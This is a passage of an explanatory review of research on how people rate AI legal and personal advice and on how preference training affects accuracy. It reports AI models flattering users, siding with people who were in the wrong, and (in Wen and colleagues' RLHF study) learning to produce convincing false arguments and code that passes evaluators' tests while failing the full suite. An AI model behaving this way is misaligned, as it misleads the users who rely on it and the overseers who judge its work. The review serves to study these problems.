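If acting on wrong advice harms a client as much as acting on correct advice helps, the warm adviser does more good, with a net benefit equivalent to helping 540 clients, compared with 450 for the blunt adviser. If wrong advice does twice as much harm, the blunt adviser does more good, by 425 to 360. The two do equal good when the harm is about 1.6 times the benefit.

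For advice on wording a polite letter to a landlord, the warm adviser is probably the better choice. The blunt adviser may be better when a tribunal deadline is involved, because a client who misses it can lose the whole claim. People are more likely to follow advice when it is given warmly, which makes correct advice more valuable and wrong advice more dangerous. The raters in the example give B the same extra point for warmth as C, although Dana would be better off if she found B less convincing.

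## How people judge legal and personal advice from AI

Many people now have to decide whether to trust an AI model's legal advice. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, describes a survey of 3,287 people that ran from December 2025 to January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had faced a legal dispute in the past two years, 233, or about one in six, had asked an AI chatbot for help with it. Several experiments have recorded what people think of such advice, but fewer have established whether it was right.

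### Eighteen legal questions, answered twice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, wrote 18 short requests for legal advice, six each on traffic, planning and property, modelled on questions from a Reddit forum about UK law. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered each one in a paragraph. Three lawyers, one for each area, answered the same questions without seeing the AI's replies. One of the lawyers co-wrote the paper.

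In the first experiment, 100 UK residents each read nine answers from the AI and nine from the lawyers. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Only half of them saw who had written each answer. The second experiment repeated the task with 78 new people, none of whom saw who had written the answers.

| Experiment | Participants | AI's advice | Lawyers' advice |
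|---|---|---|---|
| First, author hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, author named | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, author hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people didn't know the author, they were more willing to act on the AI's advice, and both differences were statistically significant. The gaps were small on a nine-point scale, and the averages near 7 mean that people were willing to act on most of what they read. But if the gaps between each person's two averages follow a bell curve, about 71% of the first group and 64% of the second rated the AI higher.

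Most of the gap disappeared in the group that was told who wrote the advice, mainly because that group rated the lawyers higher. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people felt they ought to trust a lawyer. However, the evidence that naming the author made a difference is weak (p = 0.04).

In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed who had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Readers in the first two experiments may therefore have had some idea who wrote each answer, but not a reliable one.

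Three of the AI's answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer". Schneiders and colleagues deleted these phrases before the third experiment, but the first two experiments used the answers unedited, so some readers may have thought a lawyer wrote them. That mistake can't explain much of the preference for the AI's answers. The lawyers' average was about half a point higher when people saw their name, and the same increase for three of the 18 AI answers would raise the AI's average by less than 0.1.

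The small number of lawyers is a bigger limitation. For example, only one lawyer answered the planning questions, and another lawyer who wrote more plainly might have beaten the AI.

### Why the harder text did better

The AI's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues measured readability with Lix, which adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words longer than six letters. The AI's answers scored 72 (very difficult) and the lawyers' scored 57 (difficult). Clients often say they want clear explanations, so one might have expected people to prefer the lawyers' answers.

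Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers mistook complexity for quality. That is plausible, because readers who can't judge the law may treat legal vocabulary as a sign of expertise, much as one person who bought a will admired its scroll work and fonts. But the experiments didn't vary complexity on its own. The AI was also more decisive, while lawyers tend to hedge, and either difference might have produced the preference.

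Readers may also have had a better reason to prefer the AI's advice, since they were asked how confident they would feel *acting* on it and at least one of the AI's answers gave them more to act on. The question came from a tenant whose landlord had agreed to a dog and was now threatening eviction. The lawyer discussed whether a conversation can vary a lease and cited a Supreme Court ruling, but never told the tenant what to do. The AI mentioned that the tenant would need evidence of the landlord's consent, and suggested negotiating and then going to a housing charity.

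Schneiders and colleagues did not assess the accuracy of the advice, which they considered irrelevant to their purpose, so their study can't show that people prefer wrong advice. In one of their published examples, a homeowner wrote that the council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The AI advised complying with the council. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. The AI also cited section 106 of the planning act, which actually deals with obligations such as a developer's promise to pay for a school. A homeowner who trusted the AI might have given up a fence he was entitled to build.

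Other tests have compared how good a legal answer sounds with whether it is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) scored AI answers on how closely they addressed the question and on whether they were correct, and found almost no correlation between the two (0.08). In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a Polish examining committee gave AI-written judgments high marks for style and language but zero for their use of legal provisions, a failing that a lay reader could have missed.

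### When preferring the AI is sensible

AI models have improved considerably since GPT-4o. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), the best accuracy on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, rose from about 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026. The best result was 55% on Legal Research Bench, a stricter test that counts an answer only if it meets every criterion.

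If an AI model gives better advice than the available lawyer, people who prefer it are right to do so, even if they can't say why. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested four AI products and a group of lawyers on 200 questions like those that come up in US private practice. The AI products averaged 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research* (2025), although the lawyers did better on four of the ten question types.

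Experts can prefer AI answers too, even when they don't know who wrote them. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, by Stone, Salinas and colleagues, 16 American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions that a student might ask about contract law. They then made 2,918 blind comparisons between AI and human answers, and chose the AI answer about 75% of the time. They marked 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12% of their colleagues'. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* adds that the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so the professors weren't simply rewarding longer answers.

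These were teaching questions, so no student risked serious legal consequences, such as losing a home, by following a bad answer. Experts can also be biased. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated the same documents as more correct when they were labelled as written by a human. But hiding the author removes that bias, and the professors' verdict makes it harder to dismiss lay people's preference as merely a liking for long words.

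Schneiders and colleagues collected lay ratings and Stone and colleagues collected expert grades, but neither study collected both. Collecting both for the same answers would show whether lay readers can tell a good answer from a bad one or merely favour a source that is better on average. To illustrate the difference with the accuracy scores from Vals AI's test, suppose that the AI gives correct advice on 80% of questions and a lawyer on 71%, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

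| How a reader chooses between the two answers | Chance of ending up with correct advice |
|---|---|
| At random | 75.5% |
| Always takes the AI's | 80% |
| Takes the correct one whenever there is one | 94% |

A reader who always takes the AI's answer over the lawyer's does better than one who chooses at random, but gets less than a quarter of the possible benefit. When only one of the two answers is correct, it is the lawyer's answer 38% of the time, and this reader always misses it. Preferring AI to lawyers also doesn't help a rater choose between two answers from the same AI model.

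Asking lay people to rate accuracy directly doesn't solve this. In *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (2025), 100 users scored four AI systems for accuracy as well as satisfaction. If those users knew no more law than most clients, their accuracy scores can be doubted for the same reason as the competence ratings in Hill's survey.

Accuracy on test questions may also overstate the quality of advice in practice, because clients leave out important details. In *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other undergraduates read about real Chinese civil cases and then described them from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 87% of the details that experts considered important, while the other students included 68%. An AI model could answer test questions about the three-month limit correctly and still mislead Dana if she never mentioned when she lost her job.

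### Trust without feedback

Testing whether people rely on an AI adviser because it is right requires controlling how often it is right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability. The questions were hard enough that 90 students in a trial run averaged 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

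Participants answered all 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In the first experiment, the researchers told the AI model which answer to argue for, so that in the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. They used the fifth conversation to test how much influence the model had kept.

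When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the model that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of participants, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. They also found little evidence that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood, except when people were already confident of their first answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

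In another experiment, where participants received feedback, they trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. People who know that AI models are usually right on such questions might reasonably start with more trust in them. The researchers had also instructed the unhelpful models to defend wrong answers, which a commercial model would not normally do on purpose. But the result without feedback is discouraging for legal advice, where the client may never learn the correct answer, or may learn it only when the tribunal rules.

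A client can sometimes get feedback by checking the advice. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, read 153 accounts on Reddit by people who had used AI for a real legal matter. About 17% reported checking the advice against another AI model, an authoritative source or a professional. In about 20% of the discussions, the user asked the forum to assess the advice while there was still time to change course. Most reported neither, though some may have checked without mentioning it. Fifteen people compared the answers of several AI models, which can catch some mistakes but not those that all the models make.

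### Advice that takes the user's side

Many people ask AI models for advice about quarrels with friends, partners or colleagues, where there is no statute to look up. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in this kind of advice. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

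Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models on 11,587 requests and statements. The models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, which seems to be an average gap in percentage points. For one set, the researchers chose 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum agreed that the writer was in the wrong, so the human figure was zero. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

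Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured how such advice affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts based on posts whose writers the forum had blamed. They read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either supported or criticised them over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how supportive advice changed participants' answers on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with critical advice.

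| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | -1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 | -1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | -0.49 | +0.46 |

Supportive advice reduced people's willingness to apologise or make amends by 28%, 21% and 10%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given supportive advice. Yet people rated the supportive advice as better, and those given it by an AI also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

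The evidence that the higher-rated advice was wrong is clearest for the imagined conflicts, where a crowd on Reddit had blamed the person whose side the reply took. The crowd's judgment isn't authoritative, but this comes fairly close to showing that people prefer bad advice when it favours them. In the live chats, nobody had judged the conflict, so some participants may have been in the right. In those cases, the critical model gave bad advice and deserved its lower rating.

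The experiments also had no neutral adviser for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as support. So the differences may come as much from criticism lowering people's confidence as from support raising it.

A friendly tone mattered much less to readers than taking the user's side. The first experiment varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, which had no significant effect on how people rated its quality or judged their own behaviour. Training a model to sound warm can still make it less accurate, according to research reviewed in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). For Dana, a reply that took her side would confirm her belief that she still has time to file.

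In the second experiment, people gave higher ratings to replies that supposedly came from a human. But support from an AI shifted their opinion of their own behaviour about as much as support from a person did.

### High ratings, same donations

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that Cheng's human comparisons came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people like to argue. Cheng and colleagues, however, got similar results using judgements from paid online workers. Maier and colleagues instead had people and the newer ChatGPT-5.5 give advice in the same setting.

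Participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with the AI, some did so with another participant, and the rest decided without a discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by 0.91 to 0.98 standard deviations. Differences that large mean that if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had talked to the AI would give the higher rating about three times out of four. But donations were about the same in both groups.

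| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The results are compatible with AI advice reducing the average donation by up to £10 or increasing it by about £1, compared with no advice.

The transcripts help explain why the ratings differed but the donations did not. The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, shared more facts and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. It also affirmed what the user intended in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. But when advisers suggested a specific amount, the averages were almost identical (£36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans).

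When asked directly what to do with the money, the AI gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so it had not started out with the same opinion as the participants. Maier and colleagues conclude that it moved towards the user's view in conversation. The amount participants had planned to give before the chat strongly predicted what they gave afterwards.

A rating of how convincing an adviser is is therefore a poor measure of whether the adviser changed anyone's mind, and people can easily find advice convincing when it supports what they already meant to do. Cheng's participants also gave high ratings to advice that took their side, but in that study the advice was associated with a large difference in what they were prepared to do. The ratings from the two studies alone would not show which advice had made the difference.

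The donation had no correct answer, so these participants may have been right to value an adviser who gave them facts and reasons and left the choice to them. But a question about a filing deadline does have a correct answer. If Dana already plans to file in the fifth month and an AI model agrees with her, the advice will not change her decision, and she will still file two months late.

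## What preference data rewards and what training on it does to accuracy

The experiments on AI advice recorded how people rated answers that researchers had picked for them. Developers train models on much larger collections of people's choices between answers. Some of these collections are public, and researchers have searched them for traits that the preferred answers share. Researchers have also trained models on human approval, or on warmer text, and checked whether the models made more mistakes.

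### What raters choose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that the AI company Anthropic collected from paid workers. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Workers also favored truthful answers, so being false counted against an answer even when it matched the user's views.

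Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that people's overall preference scores reflect many kinds of error but under-represent factual mistakes and inconsistency. When the researchers varied how assertive the answers were, annotators preferred the more assertive ones, and the assertiveness distorted their judgement of how many errors an answer contained. Assertiveness may also have helped the AI in Schneiders and colleagues' experiments, where its legal advice was more decisive than the lawyers'.

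Sometimes the best answer agrees with the user, as it would have if Dana had written that she had three months to file. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and rate how far the answer went along with it, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader's verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

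They applied the grader to three datasets. The HH-RLHF workers chose between answers as if they had written the request themselves. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, voted on answers to their own questions. Annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time for Community Alignment, a project on how people's values differ.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference (more minus less) |
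|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in the third. This preference is weak, but strong training can magnify it.

The averages also hide wide variation between kinds of claim. In HH-RLHF, the difference was +14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and only +3.4 when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, the difference was larger for invalid moral or personal claims (+23.4) than for valid factual ones (+14.2). Its visitors were much like Cheng and colleagues' participants, who gave higher ratings to advice that took their side. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers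 that challenged invalid moral or personal claims (-2.3).

For legal advice, the most interesting comparison is between low-stakes and high-stakes claims. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was 7.8 points for low-stakes claims and 16.3 for high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9, and in Community Alignment it stayed near zero. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that agreement wins more often when people rate answers to their own questions, which might explain the high figure in Chatbot Arena. But the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions, so this explanation is only a guess.

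Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the claim that raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them. They also warn that if most users' claims are valid, raters can reward agreement for good reasons and a model may still learn that agreement is rewarded. Their figures don't separate agreement from other qualities, so raters may sometimes have preferred the more agreeable answer because it was clearer. Sharma and colleagues accounted for other features and still found an effect of agreement.

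### Length, citations and leaderboards

Length and citations can win votes too, whatever the user believes. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web before answering. To find out what influenced the votes, they added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length as the only extra feature, it becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(gap between the models + b × difference in length)))

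The votes determine b, which was 0.334 for length. Leaderboard operators can use the same method to estimate how models would rank if their answers were equally long or had equal numbers of headings and lists.

Suppose model X wins 55% of its comparisons with model Y, which corresponds to a gap of 0.20 in log-odds. If X's answers are one unit longer on the study's normalised scale, length contributes 0.334 to that gap, which leaves -0.13 between the models themselves. At equal length, X would win only 47% of comparisons. On questions that asked for a simple fact, the length coefficient b was only 0.156, and with that value X would still win 51%.

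This kind of adjustment removes credit for useful detail along with credit for padding. An answer to a tenant may be longer because it mentions the evidence she needs. The adjustment also doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so the new ranking is still based on popularity.

Miroyan and colleagues used an AI system to sort the citations in about 800 conversations by whether the linked page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. Users favoured answers with more supporting citations (b = 0.29) and, almost as strongly, answers with more irrelevant ones (b = 0.27). One extra unit of either would raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

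The votes can't prove that the citations themselves won people over, since answers with many citations may be better in other ways. It is still worrying that irrelevant citations did so well. Some linked to a page on a related subject, and others accompanied claims that went slightly beyond the source. A reader of legal advice would have to open the cited case and understand it to notice either problem.

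When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected if users had voted at random.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A visitor to Chatbot Arena sees two answers, but a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually sees only one, like a client rating a lawyer. In April 2025, OpenAI used these clicks as an extra reward signal when it trained an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

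OpenAI's update combined training on user feedback with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought user feedback had probably made things worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI gave no results for the same update without user feedback, so nobody outside the company can say how much the feedback contributed.

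OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on users' reactions. The company had let a few users try the update and looked at their clicks, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. The results were good, as one might expect from a model just trained to earn thumbs-up. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

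Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model that behaved badly even if users liked it. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether these measures worked. When Wu and colleagues reviewed current models from eight developers in October 2026, they found few comparable measurements for the newest ones.

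OpenAI said it had seen memory of the user make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested this by giving 14 models a profile of the user directly before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points without any new training.

### Training on approval

OpenAI changed too many things at once for anyone to isolate the effect of training on approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested that effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote a program.

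Two reward models were tried for the reading task, one that predicted how people had judged similar arguments and one that predicted votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available, because a trial had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The readers could see the passage but had only three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

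| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. With the first reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They put in as much effort as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

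The trained reading model produced more believable false evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model produced tangled code that could pass every test an evaluator devised and still fail the full test suite. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

But the reading experiment had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages very short during training. In about 87% of the examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

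Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer model and giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated the training for only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Truncation also affected the programming task, but less severely, as the length limit cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

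Wen and colleagues said they deliberately withheld information from the reward models because human evaluators don't have the full picture either. They have a point, since someone who rates an adviser's argument without looking up the statute judges it much as those reward models did. But this means the experiment shows what happens when almost nothing in the reward depends on correctness, so its error rates are a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. The repeat is encouraging about rewards that depend more on correctness, since a reward based on ordinary people's votes raised accuracy by 23 points once the reward model could see the source.

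### Training for warmth

Developers can also change a model's manner by training it on examples in the tone they want. This method needs no ratings, so it can show whether making a model warmer leads it to make more errors even when nobody is rewarding them.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4o itself.

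Each model answered questions with known answers before and after training. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, from starting rates between 4% and 35%. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average for plain questions.

The gap in error rate between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness. When the user added a false belief, for example that London was the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

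Ibrahim and colleagues then looked for other explanations. The warm models gave shorter answers, but allowing for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. All five models did about as well as before on school mathematics, and four did on a standard test of general knowledge, so training had not simply damaged their general abilities. Telling a model to be warm, without any training, also tended to increase errors, though by less and not as consistently.

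Their most important control was to train three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that the two sets of answers may have differed in more than warmth, but the result makes it hard to attribute the warm models' higher error rates to the conversations or the training process alone.

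### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, blame the training data rather than empathy. They respond to the preprint of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), which had already used the cold-style control on two models. Shi and colleagues argue that training a model on casual conversations, whatever their tone, may make it worse at exam-like questions, and that a proper test needs the original answers as a control.

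Shi and colleagues first tried eight sets of instructions on two models, without training them, and measured the effects on 11 datasets. The results depended on the model. Under the warm instructions from Ibrahim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini's score on school mathematics fell from 91.5% to 84.6%, while a small Llama model's rose from 39% to 65%. The same instructions cut the Llama model's score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. When GPT-4o-mini was told to be warm only about emotional matters, its mathematics score stayed within about a point of the original.

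For the training experiment, they prepared 15,870 conversations in three versions. The no-tone version had the original answers. The warm version had warm rewrites of all of them, and the adaptive version had answers whose tone matched the question, for example direct for mathematics and warm for personal troubles. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. Here is the row of results for school mathematics.

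| Model | Before training | No-tone data | Warm data | Adaptive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 39% | 25% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen | 83% | 84% | 80% | 91% |
| DeepSeek | 82% | 55% | 59% | 65% |

The Llama model lost 14 points with the no-tone data and nothing with the warm data. Warmth can't explain that loss, and a poor match between the conversations and the test can't fully explain it either, because the warm version used the same conversations. Rewriting may have tidied up the original answers. The model also lost 9 points with the adaptive data, even though its answers on mathematics were meant to be direct, which is further evidence against warmth as the cause.

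The Qwen model lost no accuracy with the no-tone data and a little with the warm data, as one would expect if warmth caused the loss. It gained 8 points with the adaptive data, which suggests that matching the tone to the question can help. The DeepSeek model lost a lot of accuracy with all three versions, and the most with the no-tone data, which supports Shi and colleagues' explanation.

This row challenges the warmth study less than it seems to, because Ibrahim and colleagues found no loss on school mathematics. The scores also depend on more than mathematical ability, because changing the instructions moved the Llama model's score by 26 points. On trivia, where the warmth study did find a loss, the Qwen model's score fell from 54% to 49% after training on no-tone data and to 45% after training on warm data. The training data and the warmth each seem to account for about half of that drop.

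The full table covers three models on ten tests besides the one for empathy, which makes 30 comparisons. Training on the no-tone data lowered the score in 24 of them. Training on the warm data produced a lower score than training on the no-tone data in 11, a higher score in 16 and the same score in three. For these models, then, the choice of conversations lowered scores more consistently than the warm rewriting did.

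This doesn't overturn the result of the cold-style control, in which the conversations stayed the same and only the warm version consistently reduced accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues used larger models than Shi and colleagues and about a tenth as many conversations, and GPT-4o had rewritten their warm examples. If it also rewrote the cold ones, both sets would have benefited from any tidying, whereas Shi and colleagues compared rewritten answers with originals. Any of these differences might explain why the control group lost accuracy in one study and not in the other.

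Shi and colleagues also found a drawback to warmth in a second experiment, which used a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. The set had a warm version and an adaptive one. Most scores changed little, but on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, all three models did worse with the warm version than with the adaptive one. The Llama model's honesty score fell from 50% to 27% with warm examples and to 42% with adaptive ones.

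The two teams also measured agreement differently. Ibrahim and colleagues added false facts to questions, while Shi and colleagues asked about philosophy, politics and research, where a user's opinion is seldom simply wrong. The finding that warm models accept more false beliefs therefore still lacks a close replication.

My reading of the dispute would be easier to defend if one team had trained the same models on original, cold and warm answers.

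### Rewarding empathy directly

Neither set of warm examples involved a reward. Shi and colleagues came closer to training on ratings in a smaller experiment. An AI judge scored a Qwen model's answers mainly for empathy, and training raised those scores. The model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its trivia score fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score from 26% to 20%, while its mathematics score stayed the same and its medical exam score rose by 2 points. This was a single training run, and the honesty test has only 125 questions, so its score fell by only seven or eight answers.

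Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead an AI grader to favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model on rubrics that emphasised these values or played them down. Inappropriate agreement ended about 3 percentage points higher with the emphasis than without it. Values picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. A rubric can therefore favour sycophancy, as a human rater can, but the effect was modest even for values chosen to produce it.

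Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to talk into harmful answers. They tried to avoid this by changing the training examples so that the user was disagreeable and the model stayed warm while calming things down. This approach seems sensible for legal advice too, where a model has to be kind to people without giving way to them.

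### How much of this applies to legal advice

None of these training experiments tested legal advice. Shi and colleagues included 500 legal examples in their smaller training set, but none of their 11 datasets tests legal knowledge. The reading task in Wen and colleagues' study is somewhat like checking a lawyer's memo, since the evaluator has a long source and too little time, but its questions were not about law.

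Medicine is the closest subject to law that the two warmth studies tested, and their results on it disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues found their largest increase in errors on medical exam questions. Shi and colleagues' warm and no-tone models scored within a point of each other on the same kind of question. Exam questions also list possible answers, unlike a client's questions.

When Ibrahim and colleagues added statements that the stakes were high, the gap between warm and original models remained at 7.4 points. They also found early evidence that warm models wrongly side with users more often when giving personal advice, although most of their tests used questions with clear answers.

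Emotional messages may make a model less accurate even if it hasn't been trained to be warm. When Shi and colleagues added a sentence expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama model's score fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. A tenant who expects to lose her home by the weekend could easily write such a sentence, and she would still need to know about the court order.

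Dana's question in the fifth month would combine distress with a false belief about the deadline. When questions in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests combined emotion with a false belief, warm models' error rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than the original models'. This is a reason to expect a warmer model to tell her more often that she still has time, but the tests covered trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical exams, not legal advice.

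## Dividing the judgement between clients and experts

Clients and raters can reward only what they notice. One remedy is to ask them only about that, and to have someone who knows the law judge the rest. In the legal aid pilot, Moorhead and colleagues asked clients about service and had solicitors grade the files. Whether this works depends on how well each group judges its part, and experts miss things too.

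### Clients who grade communication alone

Students at the Glasgow Graduate School of Law had to pass a practice interview with a client on their way to becoming solicitors. The school's part-time tutors, who were experienced lawyers, graded the interviews from videotape. In *Valuing What Clients Think*, Barton, Cunningham and colleagues (2006) tested whether trained lay people could grade them instead. They used standardised clients, a method borrowed from medical schools in which a test client plays the same part for every student and then grades the interview.

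In a first trial in 2005, other students played the clients. Across 234 interviews, their answers to 13 questions about the interviewer had essentially no correlation with the tutors' answers. The student clients tended to improvise, volunteer too much or hold facts back.

For the main trial in 2006, the school trained nine lay people from a mostly retired group and rewrote the form. Barton and colleagues also removed the questions about legal advice, because they thought lay people could judge it only if legal experts briefed them first. The new assessment had three parts.

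| Part | Content | Who graded it | Marks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eight items on communication, each scored from 1 to 5 | Client and tutor | 80 |
| B | Seven yes-or-no items on whether the student asked for particular facts | Client and tutor | 14 |
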